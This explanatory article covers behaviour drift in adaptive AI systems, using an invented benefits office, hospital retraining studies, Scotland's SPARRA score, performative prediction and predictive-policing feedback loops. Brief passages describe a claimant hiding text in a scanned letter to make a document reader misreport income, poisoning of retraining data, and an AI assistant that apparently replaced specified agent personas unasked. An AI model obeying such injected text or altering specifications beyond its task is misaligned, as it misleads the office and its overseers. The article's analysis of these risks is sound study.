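# Behaviour drift in adaptive AI systems and the effects of changes in connected systems

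## What adaptation and drift mean

Behaviour drift is a lasting change in what an AI system does on comparable inputs, measured against a recorded baseline. The baseline consists of the inputs, outputs and settings recorded for a named version under stated conditions. Drift matters when an organisation tests a system once and then relies on it for months or years, as a hospital does with software that screens X-rays or a public office with software that sorts claims. During that time, the system may keep learning, its supplier may replace a part, and the people it serves or the computer systems it exchanges data with may change. Any of these changes can make an old test a poor guide to present behaviour, but they work differently and need different remedies.

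### Models, systems and adaptation

"The AI" can mean a model or a system. In *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) screened 896 academic papers and reviewed more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents, and found the line between the two terms blurred. They propose that, for neural networks, a model consists of trained parameters (the numbers set during training) and an architecture (the structure that holds them). A system is the model plus other components, including an interface for inputs and outputs.

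When studying drift, it helps to define the system broadly, as the model together with the data feeds, instructions, memory, tools, thresholds and human steps through which it has its effect. For example, Sun and colleagues describe a case in which a Chinese court convicted the developers of an application called AlienChat of producing obscene materials. The court placed the fault with the system rather than the underlying model, because components around the model had elicited the behaviour.

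An AI system is adaptive if its behaviour can change after release through retraining, stored memory, new tools or changed workflows. According to the OECD's *What is AI?*, developers may train a system once, periodically or continually, and later adaptation may invalidate assurances they gave at deployment. The European Union's AI Act uses the term "adaptiveness" more narrowly. In the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025), it refers to self-learning during use, after which the system may give different results for the same inputs. A system without this capacity can still be an AI system under the Act, and its behaviour can still change if its operator retrains it.

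### An invented benefits office

The benefits office in this example and all its figures are invented. The office receives housing support claims with scanned papers and handles them in four steps.

- A document reader, leased from an outside supplier, extracts income, rent and household size from the papers.
- A risk scorer, trained on past claims, turns those figures into a score between 0 and 1, which estimates the chance that paying the claim as submitted would be an overpayment.
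- Claims that score 0.7 or more go into a caseworker queue, where staff check them by hand. The office pays the rest unchecked.
- A letter-writing assistant, built on a supplier's language model, drafts the letter that tells the claimant the result.

If the office wants evidence about its risk scoring, the system is the scorer, its threshold and the caseworkers' checks. The document reader and the letter-writing assistant are then connected systems, meaning other models, databases, agents or services that supply inputs to a system, use its outputs or act on the same people. The director could instead draw the boundary around all four steps, and the connected systems would then be those outside it, such as a tax authority's income register. Either boundary is defensible, but the office should record which one it has chosen, because the same event can be behaviour drift within one boundary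 and only a change of inputs within the other.

### Where a change can start

What happens to claimants at time *t* depends on three things:

$$O(t) = F\big(S(t),\ N(t),\ P(t)\big)$$

Here *O* is the outcome (who gets a check, who gets paid, what the letter contains), *S* is the system, *N* is the set of connected systems, and *P* is the population (the claimants, their circumstances, and the rules that determine what each is owed). *F* is the way *S*, *N* and *P* combine. The formula is only used to locate a change, so nobody needs to know *F* in full.

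Any one of the three can change while the other two stay fixed. If the office lowers its threshold from 0.7 to 0.6, only *S* changes, and the queue grows even though the same people are sending the same papers. Changes to *S* are routine in medicine too. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* notes that commercial AI models for reading mammograms receive regular software updates after regulators have cleared them.

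Scores can also change when the scorer does not. If the document reader's supplier changed it to record an unreadable rent figure as a zero instead of a blank, scores would rise, because claims for housing support with no rent look odd. Only *N* would have changed. Something close to this has happened in breast screening. *Identifying and understanding significant change due to drift when assessing AI models* (Rotalinti, Ordish and colleagues, 2026) reports the views of an expert group hosted by the UK medicines regulator. It describes a retrospective evaluation in which a software update to the mammography equipment tripled the rate at which an AI system recalled women for further tests, although the AI model had not changed.

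*P* alone could change if a large employer closed and many of its former staff then claimed as self-employed. Similarly, Rotalinti and colleagues note that a shift in the population can change how many people land above a medical treatment threshold without any change in the model's parameters.

Holding two of the three fixed simplifies analysis, but they do not stay fixed over longer periods. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) separates exogenous data shifts, such as population ageing, from endogenous ones, which the deployed model itself causes. If claimants learn that missing rent papers lead to a check, they will send more papers, and next year's *P* will depend partly on this year's *S*. A feedback loop occurs when a system's outputs alter the data from which it, or another system, later learns.

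### Drift in the data

The statistical terms describe the data. Let *X* be the figures that reach the scorer and *Y* the correct answer, which here is whether paying the claim would be an overpayment. Pr stands for probability, to distinguish it from the population *P*, and *t* and *u* are two dates.

Data drift is a change in the mix of inputs:

$$\Pr\nolimits_t(X) \neq \Pr\nolimits_u(X)$$

A change in the frequency of outcomes, or target drift, means that overpayments become commoner or rarer overall:

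$$\Pr\nolimits_t(Y) \neq \Pr\nolimits_u(Y)$$

Concept drift is a change in the relation between the inputs and the correct answer, so that the same claim now has a different correct answer, or different odds of one:

$$\Pr\nolimits_t(Y \mid X) \neq \Pr\nolimits_u(Y \mid X)$$

*Characterizing Concept Drift* (Webb, Hyde and colleagues, 2015) illustrates the last of these with tax law. When the law changes, the attributes associated with being a compliant taxpayer also change, even if no taxpayer has done anything new.

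The three quantities are tied together:

$$\Pr\nolimits_t(Y) = \sum_x \Pr\nolimits_t(Y \mid X = x)\,\Pr\nolimits_t(X = x)$$

So, as Webb and colleagues observe, the frequency of outcomes can change only if the mix of inputs or the relation between inputs and answers changes. Suppose 5% of claims from employees and 20% of claims from self-employed people would be overpayments. If 10% of claimants are self-employed, the overall rate is 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 20% = 6.5%. If the self-employed share rises to 40%, the overall rate becomes 11% through data drift alone. If the share stays at 10% but a new rule raises their overpayment rate to 30%, the overall rate becomes 7.5% through concept drift alone. The two kinds of drift can also cancel out. If the self-employed share doubles to 20% while their overpayment rate falls to 12.5%, the overall rate is still 6.5%, and an office that watched only the total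 would miss both changes.

Detecting data drift does not identify its cause. Rotalinti and colleagues class both the scanner update and a change in patients' ages or diets as input drift, because both change the distribution of the numbers reaching the model. In the notation above, the scanner update changes *N*, while the change in patients changes *P*. The distribution can also differ between a trial and live use. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* evaluated version 1.2 of Google's mammography system on 115,973 past mammograms from five National Health Service screening services, and then at 12 sites in a live trial that did not affect patients' care. The live trial revealed a distribution shift, and the threshold needed recalibration.

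Drift also varies in its timing. Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer (2023), in *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift*, distinguish abrupt drift, incremental drift (a smooth passage from one distribution to another), gradual drift (a period in which samples come from both the old and the new distributions) and recurring drift. For example, a new benefits law taking effect on 1 April would cause abrupt drift, while a yearly rise in claims from seasonal workers would be recurring drift.

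Published work uses all these names inconsistently, which will confuse readers who move between fields. Webb and colleagues apply "concept drift" to any change in the joint distribution of *X* and *Y*, including data drift. They also list "prior probability shift" as a common name for a change in Pr(*Y* | *X*), while *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* (2020) uses it only for a change in class proportions. Rotalinti and colleagues treat concept drift as a type of "model drift", and count a manufacturer's new decision threshold as an instance of it, although a threshold is part of the system, not the data. *AI Assurance* (2026) instead uses "model drift" for silent updates, which are changes that suppliers make to hosted models without telling users. The most misleading case may be *From Determinism to Delegation* (2026), which gives the usual formulas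 for data drift and concept drift under the heading "Behavioral Drift", although neither formula contains a term for anything the system does.

### Drift in behaviour

That missing term is the system's output. Call it *A*. Behaviour drift is a lasting change in Pr(*A* | *X*), that is, in what comes out for a given input. Concept drift is a change in Pr(*Y* | *X*), in what should come out. For the scorer and its threshold, which have no information about a claim beyond *X*, accuracy combines both with the mix of inputs:

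$$\text{Accuracy}(t) = \sum_x \Pr\nolimits_t(X = x) \sum_y \Pr\nolimits_t(A = y \mid X = x)\,\Pr\nolimits_t(Y = y \mid X = x)$$

A system's accuracy can fall while its behaviour stays the same, because the inputs or the correct answers have changed. For example, a fixed scorer that still applies last year's income rules after the law has changed is wrong more often, but its behaviour has not drifted. Rotalinti and colleagues similarly warn that worse performance does not by itself identify concept drift, since changes in the inputs or in outcome frequency can also worsen performance.

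People also mistake random variation between runs for drift. The scorer gives the same score for the same figures every time, so any difference on a rerun is a real change. The letter-writing assistant's output can vary on a rerun, because a language model usually picks its words partly at random. Suppose the assistant's true rate of stating the appeal deadline is 95%. In a sample of 100 letters, the standard error is √(0.95 × 0.05 / 100), about 2.2 percentage points, so a month in which 91 letters state the deadline is unremarkable. In 2,500 independent letters, the standard error is 0.44 points, and 91% would be strong evidence of a change. For agents, which are systems that take sequences of steps using tools, *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) recommends repeated runs to set a band of normal variation, because success rates differ substantially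 between trials of the same task. Statistical methods for detecting drift build on such a band.

A deliberate improvement also changes Pr(*A* | *X*), but it differs from drift because someone has authorised the change, tested the new version against the intended behaviour (what the responsible body has written down as required, with measurable limits) and recorded a new baseline. Without those steps, even a beneficial change counts as drift for the office, and Rotalinti and colleagues likewise hold that an unexpected improvement warrants scrutiny. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) points out that new model versions, prompt templates (reusable instructions to a language model) or reference documents can alter behaviour with no visible change to the host application's code. *Behavioral Assurance for Socially Deployed AI Agents* (2026) describes a team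 that moved its system to a new development environment and found that three of its six specified agent personas had been replaced by unspecified ones, apparently by an AI assistant in that environment. This happened before any user had interacted with the system, so a baseline taken on the first day of service would have recorded the wrong personas as normal.

Finally, an attack may leave a system's ordinary behaviour unchanged. If a claimant hides text in a scanned letter that makes the document reader report a lower income, the reader gets that letter wrong but handles all others as before. If an attacker instead corrupts the records the office uses to retrain its scorer, the change lasts and affects other people's claims. Measurements would show this change as drift, but an attack caused it, so the office has to treat it as both.

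### Two hard cases

A fixed scorer's error rate can rise because the applicants have changed. For example, a scorer might make mistakes on 4% of claims from employees and 12% of those from self-employed people. If the self-employed share goes from 10% to 40%, its overall error rate rises from 4.8% to 7.2%. This is data drift and a loss of accuracy, but not behaviour drift, because the scorer still treats comparable inputs as it always did. The office must still act, since more claimants are suffering mistakes and the system may now fall short of its intended behaviour. The remedy is a scorer that handles self-employed claims better. Looking for a faulty update would waste time, because the scorer has not changed.

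Whether the system has drifted also depends on where its boundary is drawn. More self-employed claimants probably means more scores above 0.7 and a longer queue, and hurried caseworkers may check each claim less thoroughly. Because their checks are part of *S*, the system has drifted if comparable claims now get a weaker check, even though the model inside it is fixed.

A model's accuracy can stay constant while its errors move from one group to another. Suppose the office retrains its scorer and reruns 1,000 stored claims, half from private tenants and half from council tenants. The old version made 40 mistakes on private tenants and 10 on council tenants, while the new one makes 10 on private tenants and 40 on council tenants. Accuracy is 95% both times, but the decision whether to flag must have changed on at least 60 claims, so this is behaviour drift. To detect it, the office needs a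 baseline that records the output for each stored claim, or at least error counts by group, because a single accuracy figure would not show the change. If the errors had moved while the scorer stayed fixed, the rerun would have matched the old outputs on every claim, and the explanation would lie in *N* or *P*. Rotalinti and colleagues add that drift of little clinical concern can still be a legal matter if it disadvantages a group that equality law protects.

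### What a rerun of the old test can reveal

Verification means producing evidence that a system meets stated requirements under stated conditions. Re-verification repeats all or part of that work because something it relied on has changed. Rerunning the original test set takes the least work. For the invented office, that set consists of figures extracted from past claims, each stored with the answer that was correct at release.

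| Source of change | Example from the office | Would a rerun reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
| System: model | The office retrains the scorer on last year's claims | Yes, if the stored claims include the kinds affected |
| System: human step | Caseworkers shorten their checks as the queue grows | No, the test ends at the score and the flag |
| Connected system that supplies inputs | The document reader begins to record unreadable rents as zero | No, unless the test starts from the scanned papers |
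| Connected system that uses outputs | A supplier silently replaces the language model behind the letters | No, the assistant needs its own test, with repeated runs |
| Population: data drift | The self-employed share of claimants rises from 10% to 40% | No, the stored claims keep the old mix |
| Population: concept drift | A new law changes what counts as income | No, the stored answers follow the old law and the scorer still passes |
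| Population reacting to the system | Claimants learn what leads to a check and alter what they submit | No, the stored claims predate the reaction |

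## Retraining on new data and on the results of past decisions

Developers usually respond to an outdated prediction model by retraining it, which means fitting it again on records that include recent cases. Whether this helps depends on where the records come from. If nobody has acted on the model's predictions, new records show how patients or claimants have changed. If people have, the records also contain the effects of their actions, which retraining builds into the next version.

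### What retraining can gain

Emergency departments want to know, soon after patients arrive, how many will need a bed. In *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction*, Williams, Sinha and colleagues (2026) built a model to predict this, using records from one hospital in the Perth area of Western Australia, and simulated six years of its use. The model estimates each patient's probability of admission from what the triage nurse records, such as age, urgency category, presenting complaint, way of arrival and time since the last hospital stay. It uses XGBoost, which adds up the results of many small decision trees.

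The team developed the model on 133,814 visits from 2016 and 2017, then tested it on 455,496 visits from 2018 to 2023, one quarter at a time. They left one version fixed, retrained another every six months and a third every quarter. Each retraining used all the data collected up to that point, and each test used only later patients.

One of their measures was AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen admitted patient has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who went home. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is a perfect ranking. They also forecast each day's admissions by adding up the patients' predicted probabilities of admission, and compared the forecast with the actual number.

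| Version, 2018 to 2023 | Mean AUROC | Average daily bed error |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 0.875 | 7.42 |
| Retrained every half-year | 0.893 | 4.02 |
| Retrained every quarter | 0.892 | 4.48 |

(The paper's abstract gives the two retrained bed errors the other way round, but its results table and main text agree on the order shown here.)

AUROC alone gives little reason to retrain the model, because it depends only on the order of the scores and doesn't measure calibration, the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. The fixed model ranked patients better in the simulation than in its training period, when its AUROC was 0.860, but its calibration worsened. Its daily bed error rose from 0.035 in training to 7.42, at a hospital that admitted roughly 62 patients a day. The hospital saw about 208 patients a day, so if a model overstated every patient's probability by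 3.6 percentage points, the ranking would stay the same but the forecast would be about 7.5 beds too high.

Most of the decline happened between 2020 and 2022, and the worst quarter was the first of 2022, when Western Australia had its first major wave of COVID-19. Retraining reduced the decline but did not prevent it, and the bed errors of the retrained versions also rose over the six years. Williams and colleagues suspect that the growing training set was part of the cause. By the start of 2022 it contained more than 436,000 visits, and only about 4% were from the latest quarter, so a sudden change in who came to the hospital had little effect on retraining.

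Retraining quarterly instead of half-yearly also made no detectable difference to AUROC, bed error or calibration. Williams and colleagues were able to isolate the effect of the extra retraining because the two versions had the same training data in the first and third quarters of each year and different data in the second and fourth.

This is decent evidence for retraining, although it comes from one hospital, one kind of model and a period that included a pandemic. The study also used old records, so no doctor or bed manager ever saw a prediction, and every retraining used data that the predictions had not affected. In live use, predictions might affect later training data. If managers opened more beds whenever the forecast was high, for example, doctors might admit borderline patients more readily, and the next training set would include those admissions.

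### How treatment hides the risk it reduces

The problem is easiest to see when patients are treated on the basis of a risk score. Suppose a clinic treats patients whose predicted risk of an emergency is 0.3 or more. For one type of patient, the untreated risk is 0.4, and treatment halves it to 0.2. The clinic retrains its model every year on the previous year's patients.

| Year | Predicted risk | Treatment | Actual risk |
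|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No model yet | No | 0.4 |
| 1 | 0.4 | Yes | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.2 | No | 0.4 |
| 3 | 0.4 | Yes | 0.2 |

In year 1 the model works as the clinic hoped. The clinic then retrains it on data from treated patients, whose risk is 0.2. That is below the threshold, so treatment stops and the risk returns to 0.4. Each version fits the previous year's data perfectly but mispredicts the risk in the year the clinic uses it. With 1,000 such patients a year, the clinic would see 3,000 emergencies in the first ten years of use, compared with 2,000 if it had never retrained the model.

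Ordinary monitoring would make this mistake more likely. At the end of year 1, the clinic's staff would find a predicted risk of 0.4 and an observed risk of 0.2. This counts as concept drift, and the standard remedy is retraining. However, the observed risk is lower because the clinic has changed how it responds to the illness, while the illness itself is the same.

Liley, Emerson and colleagues (2020), in *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias*, call this practice naive updating. They compare it to a population that vaccinates widely against influenza because the risk is high, then sees little influenza and concludes that it no longer needs the vaccine. Their general result concerns a model that its owners replace again and again:

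$$\rho_e = h(\rho_{e-1})$$

Here *ρ*ₑ is the score that the model fitted in period *e* gives to patients with certain characteristics, and *h*(*z*) is the risk that remains after doctors have acted on a score of *z*. Liley and colleagues assume that a higher score prompts a larger intervention, that interventions lower risk, and that both effects are smooth. They also assume the best case for the model, in which each version estimates the current risk exactly. Under these assumptions, the function *h* slopes downwards, and there is a single value *z*₀ at which *h*(*z*₀) = *z*₀.

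Later scores depend on how strongly doctors respond to earlier ones. If the response is mild enough, successive scores converge on *z*₀, where the score correctly predicts the risk that remains after doctors act on it. If the slope of *h* at *z*₀ is −1 or steeper, the scores tend towards a permanent oscillation between two values, unless they start exactly at *z*₀. The invented clinic is a more extreme case. Its response jumps at the threshold, so *h* is not smooth and no *z*₀ exists.

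Even if repeated retraining converges, the final score may not be the best one to use. Suppose the clinic drops its threshold and scales treatment to the score, so that the remaining risk is 0.4 × (1 − score). Successive scores are then 0.4, 0.24, 0.304 and 0.278, and they settle near 0.286. The actual risk settles there too, whereas it would have stayed at 0.24 if doctors had kept using the first score. They would also have given more treatment, so the comparison is biased in favour of the first score. But Liley and colleagues show with a counterexample that the settled score need not be the best one even when total treatment is limited.

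Interventions can also make a better method look worse. In one simulation, Liley and colleagues compared a crude score that takes only two values with a logistic regression whose mathematical form matched the simulated population. Without interventions, the average gap between predicted and true risk was 0.124 for the crude score and 0.056 for the regression. When doctors had already acted on the crude score that the regression was due to replace, the regression's gap was 0.197. A manager who compared 0.124 with 0.197 would keep the crude score. Liley and colleagues recommend comparing the old and new models on data from the same period, which helps to separate the quality of the method from the effect of the interventions.

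They discuss several solutions, each with a drawback. An organisation can model the interventions explicitly, but it then needs to know what doctors did and how patients changed between the score and the outcome. It can add data from earlier periods, but will struggle to tell whether an old model's errors come from a changing population or from treatment. It can also leave the score unchanged and adjust the treatment rules instead, but this may bring those rules under medical device regulation.

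The most direct remedy is a hold-out set, a random group of people for whom nobody calculates a score. Their outcomes show the risk without score-driven treatment, so a model fitted to them is free of this bias. If the invented clinic held out 5% of its patients, it would keep observing a risk of 0.4 in that group and would never conclude that treatment was unnecessary. However, 200 of every 1,000 held-out patients would have an emergency that treatment could have prevented.

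### Scotland's emergency admission score

Scotland has faced this problem nationally with SPARRA (Scottish Patients At Risk of Re-admission and Admission), which estimates each person's risk of an emergency hospital admission in the next 12 months. The health service has used it since 2006. Version 3 followed in 2012/13, and Public Health Scotland calculates its scores every month for most of the population. General practitioners can look up a patient's score and plan care that might keep the patient out of hospital. The developers did not change version 3's coefficients after first fitting them.

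Liley, Bohner and colleagues (2024) describe version 4, the successor to version 3, in *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission*. They combined several machine-learning methods and used the health records of about 4.8 million residents between 2013 and 2018. Version 4 had an AUROC of 0.799, against 0.781 for version 3. Despite this small difference in AUROC, the 50,000 people with the highest version 4 scores included around 4,000 more who went on to have an emergency admission or die than the 50,000 with the highest version 3 scores.

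Before deciding how to run version 4, the team tested whether a model would lose accuracy over time if it was not retrained. They trained a model on data up to May 2014 and applied it, unchanged, at five later dates up to May 2017, each time with up-to-date patient information. They found no statistically significant fall in performance. However, scores that were calculated once and not updated gradually lost accuracy because patients' health had changed. Public Health Scotland therefore planned to recalculate scores every month with an unchanged model, as it had done with version 3.

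This seems to contradict the Perth simulation, but the periods differ. The last Scottish forecasts covered the year from May 2017, well before the pandemic, and in Perth the fixed and retrained models also performed similarly in 2018. A fixed model can evidently last for years when conditions are stable, but neither result helps much in predicting how long they will stay that way.

The harder problem was that doctors had been seeing version 3 scores throughout the period from which version 4 learned. Version 3 had estimated something close to the risk under ordinary care, since earlier versions of SPARRA had covered less than 30% of the population. Version 4 estimated the risk that remained after doctors had seen version 3 and perhaps acted on it:

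$$v_3(X) \approx \Pr(\text{admission} \mid X), \qquad v_4(X) \approx \Pr(\text{admission} \mid X,\ \text{doctors have seen } v_3(X))$$

Suppose version 3 gives high scores to patients taking a certain combination of medicines, and their doctors respond by reviewing the prescriptions. The combination then looks less dangerous in later records. If version 4 replaced version 3, these patients would get lower scores and might lose the reviews that had been protecting them.

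The size of this effect in Scotland is unknown because almost any doctor could obtain the version 3 scores, which left no comparable group of patients without them. Liley and colleagues say they could not assess how the health service would behave without the scores. The developers recognised the hazard in advance, but the case includes no measurement of harm.

Ideally, a doctor would act on the version 3 score first and then on the version 4 score, so that version 4 would be predicting in the same circumstances it had learned in. The developers judged this impractical and proposed showing doctors only the higher of the two scores. If version 3 gives a patient 0.4 and version 4 gives 0.2, the doctor sees 0.4, and the care continues. Using the higher score makes both discrimination (the ability to rank patients, which AUROC measures) and calibration slightly worse.

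The proposal favours caution, and it has drawbacks beyond those small losses. If a new drug has made some condition less dangerous since 2012, version 4 may reflect that, but the old score will still be used whenever it is higher. Public Health Scotland would also have to keep running version 3 for as long as version 4 is in use. And a version 5 would be trained on data from patients whose doctors had acted on the combined score, so the same problem would arise again.

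It is unclear whether version 4 is now in use. Holyrood's *Scottish researchers develop AI-powered tool to break ground in predictive care* calls it the tool's first update in more than a decade, but the report is about its development. The 2024 paper describes deployment as still to come. In April 2026, the developers' undated project page, Vallejos Group's *Predicting emergency admissions in Scotland*, still said version 4 would be deployed soon, "replacing SPARRAv3". That wording does not make clear whether doctors will receive the higher of the two scores, and there is no confirmation that Public Health Scotland has adopted the proposal.

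### When repeated retraining settles

Predictions can also change outcomes in ways other than treatment. A bank that predicts a high risk of default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. In the clinic, by contrast, treatment makes the predicted outcome less likely. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) covers both cases in a single framework. It calls predictions performative when acting on them changes the outcomes, and examines when repeated retraining stops changing the model.

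Their central device is a map from models to data. Let *θ* stand for a model's parameters. Then *D*(*θ*) is the distribution of records, each consisting of inputs and an outcome, that arises when an organisation uses model *θ*. In ordinary machine learning there is one distribution, whatever the model. Here each model produces its own. Retraining at step *t* means finding the parameters that best fit the data produced by the current model:

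$$\theta_{t+1} = \arg\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{Z \sim D(\theta_t)}\big[\ell(Z;\theta)\big]$$

*Z* is a record, *ℓ*(*Z*; *θ*) is the loss (the penalty for model *θ*'s error on that record), and 𝔼 is the average over records. The arg min is the *θ* that makes the average loss smallest.

A model is performatively stable if retraining on the data it produces returns the same model. The value *z*₀ in the previous analysis is such a point. Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges to a single stable point if

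$$\varepsilon < \frac{\gamma}{\beta}$$

The three symbols have the following meanings.

- *ε* is the sensitivity of the data to the model. When the parameters change by some amount, the distribution of records moves by at most *ε* times that amount. The measure of movement is the earth mover's distance, the least average distance by which one would have to shift records to turn one distribution into the other.
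- *γ* is the minimum upward curvature of the loss as the parameters vary, a property called strong convexity. A high *γ* means that the best-fitting parameters stand out clearly.
- *β* is a limit on how fast the slope of the loss can change when the parameters or the records change, a property called joint smoothness.

This condition means that people's reactions to changes in the model must be weak relative to how firmly the data determine the best fit. Each round of retraining multiplies the distance from the stable point by at most *εβ*/*γ*. If *ε* = 0.2, *β* = 2 and *γ* = 1, that factor is 0.4, and at most about 1% of the original distance remains after five rounds.

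The guarantee needs all three conditions. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a later survey, repeats this warning from Perdomo and colleagues, who construct cases in which dropping any one condition stops retraining from converging. In one of their examples, which resembles the invented clinic, the outcome is 0 whenever the model's parameter is at least ½ and 1 whenever it is below, so retraining alternates between 1 and 0 without end. With a threshold, a tiny change in the score can cause a large change in what happens to people, and then no finite *ε* describes the response. This matters in practice because many public decisions use thresholds.

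A stable model does not necessarily have the smallest errors in use. Perdomo and colleagues show this with a simple model of two groups, in which the true probability of the outcome depends partly on the prediction. If the outcome is loan default, for example, the probability of default in the riskier group might be 0.7 plus a tenth of the amount by which the prediction exceeds one half, with the safer group as its mirror image. Retraining settles on a prediction of about 0.722 for the riskier group, and 72.2% of its members default. But the average squared error is slightly lower if the bank predicts 0.75. That prediction is too high, since only 72.5% default, but it causes a few more defaults in that group, which makes the outcomes slightly easier to predict. The optimal model in this theory is optimal only for prediction, and a public body would hardly count the extra defaults as an improvement.

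Perdomo and colleagues also prove that, under some further conditions on the loss, stable and optimal models lie close together when feedback is weak (small *ε*). But an organisation can rarely check how weak its feedback is, because it usually knows only the data produced by the few models it has used and has to guess what other models would produce. The theory also assumes that the same model always produces the same data. A pandemic or a new benefits law would break that assumption, so the theorem does not cover the outside changes that usually prompt retraining.

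*Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami, 2024) proves that retraining which also uses data from earlier rounds reaches a stable point in a broader class of problems, and it reports faster convergence in experiments. In the invented clinic, though, averaging all past years equally would mainly hide the problem. The predictions would be 0.4, 0.3, 0.267, 0.3, 0.28, 0.3 and so on. They would look steadier as they approached the threshold of 0.3, but treatment would keep switching on and off.

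### Records that exist only where someone looked

In all these cases the organisation learns what happened to everyone, but often an organisation learns this for only some people. The invented benefits office pays claims that score below 0.7 without checking them, so it never finds out which of them were overpayments. A bank never learns whether the people it turned away would have repaid. The system's decisions then determine which outcomes are recorded, and may also affect the outcomes themselves.

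*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) analyses software that uses past crime records to decide where to send patrols. Patrols discover crime where they go, the police record it, and the software uses the new records for its next forecast.

Ensign and colleagues' model is an urn with balls of two colours, one for each of two areas. Each day someone draws a ball and puts it back, and its colour determines where the only officer goes. If the officer finds a crime, someone adds another ball of that colour to the urn. The proportion of each colour represents the current belief about where crime happens. The model generously assumes that an officer in an area discovers crime at its true rate.

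If both areas have the same crime rate, the proportions settle at a random value, whose probabilities depend on the balls in the urn at the start, rather than at half and half. If one area has a crime rate of 10% and the other 11%, every patrol eventually goes to the second area, although a correct allocation would send only about 52% there. This happens because the second area yields slightly more records per visit, and those records lead to more visits, which produce still more records.

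Ensign and colleagues then used estimates of drug use in Oakland, California, from an earlier study by Lum and Isaac. Between the two areas with the most recorded incidents, the estimated rates would justify sending 56.7% of patrols to the first, but in the urn simulation that area's share went to 100%. Adding crimes reported by residents, which do not depend on patrols, reduced the error but did not remove it.

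Their correction discards some of the records. The chance of discarding a crime that an officer discovers equals the area's share of patrols. Suppose two areas both have a crime rate of 10%, and over 1,000 days one receives 900 visits and the other 100. Officers discover about 90 crimes in the first area and 10 in the second. Discarding 90% of the first group and 10% of the second leaves about 9 records from each, which correctly reflects the equal crime rates. Statisticians get much the same result by keeping every record and giving more weight to those that were less likely to be collected.

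With the correction, the urn's proportions appeared to converge on the estimated crime rates. Ensign and colleagues also tested the correction on PredPol, a commercial program that police in Los Angeles and elsewhere were using, in 300 simulations of a year each. Without the correction, PredPol's forecasts varied wildly between runs and did not converge on the right proportions. With it, they fluctuated considerably, but around the right proportions. An organisation could apply the correction to software without seeing its inner workings, because the correction changes only the input records.

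These results come from a mathematical model and a simulation, and they do not measure what any police force did. The correction also assumes that discovered and reported crimes reflect true crime rates. Ensign and colleagues note that there is considerable evidence against this assumption and that their remedy might fail if it is false. If officers record more offences per visit in one neighbourhood because they search more people there, adjusting for the number of visits will not remove the difference. Weighting also cannot recover information about an area that officers never visit.

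For the benefits office, the equivalent of an occasional visit is a random check. Suppose it checks a random 2% of the claims that score below 0.7. Out of 10,000 such claims it would check 200, and if 6 turned out to be overpayments, it could estimate that about 300 of the 10,000 were. When it retrains the scorer, each checked claim should count 50 times, because it represents 50 claims below the threshold. Like a hold-out set, random checks select people by chance, but they are easier to justify ethically because they subject some claimants to a delay rather than withholding help from them.

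The office also has to store whether paying each checked claim *as submitted* would have been an overpayment. That answer stays the same when the caseworker corrects the claim. If the database keeps only whether the final payment was wrong, every well-checked claim will look harmless. The next scorer would then learn that the features that used to lead to a check are signs of a safe claim, just as the clinic's model learned that its patients did not need treatment.

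### When feedback is the purpose

A defender of retraining can fairly reply that much of this feedback is the reason for having the system. A score for emergency admissions is meant to prompt care that prevents the predicted admission. The benefits office is pleased if claimants start sending complete papers to avoid a check. Perdomo and colleagues present retraining as a natural way to reach an equilibrium, where a model's predictions match the outcomes that occur when people use it. In their 2020 paper, Liley and colleagues grant that stability has practical advantages, since people are more likely to trust a score that does not fluctuate.

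They also name circumstances in which naive updating is acceptable. One is when the score doesn't prompt any action, as when surgeons use a model called EuroSCORE II only to tell patients their outlook. Another is when accurate prediction is the only aim and the scores converge. For example, a hospital that wants to know how many beds it will need next month should predict admissions under the care patients now receive, including preventive treatment.

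The change in outcomes may be exactly what the organisation wanted, but retraining on those outcomes groups people whose risk is low without treatment with people whose risk is low because of it. This difference does not matter for forecasting demand, but it is crucial for deciding whom to treat, because the second group will be in danger if treatment stops. A score built for forecasting can therefore be accurate in every test and still be the wrong basis for withdrawing care.

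Before retraining, an organisation has to decide whether its score should estimate the risk without intervention or the risk under present practice. It also has to record who received an intervention and when. In the invented clinic, such a record would show at the end of year 1 that all the patients with an observed risk of 0.2 had been treated, which would give the clinic a reason to keep treating them. The clinic would still not know their untreated risk in later years unless it left some patients untreated or estimated the effect of treatment in another way.

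## Agents that change through memory, tools and self-training

An agent built on a language model can change without anyone retraining it. Suppose the benefits office's letter-writing assistant saves a note after each letter, recording what it wrote and how the claimant rated it, and adds the most relevant notes to its instructions before it writes the next one. The model's weights (its trained parameters) stay as the supplier delivered them, but its instructions contain different notes in June than in January, so the same claim can lead to a different letter.

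Agents that update themselves through memory, tools or self-training do so during ordinary work, and nobody has to approve the new version. Retraining a risk score, by contrast, takes a decision, a dataset and usually a test.

### The update after each task

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, give a general rule for such agents:

$$\theta_{i+1} = f(\theta_i,\ \tau_i,\ r_i), \qquad \theta = (\mathcal{M},\ \text{mem},\ \mathcal{T},\ \mathcal{W})$$

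Here *θ* covers everything about the agent that can change, not just model parameters. It includes the language model *M*, the memory *mem*, the tools *T* and the workflow *W*, which is the sequence of steps and model calls that produces an answer. *τ*ᵢ is the record of what the agent did on task *i*, and *r*ᵢ is the feedback, which may come from the environment or from the agent's own assessment. The function *f* turns these into a revised agent, and one update can change several components. An agent that changes its own model, memory, tools or workflow in this way is called a self-evolving agent.

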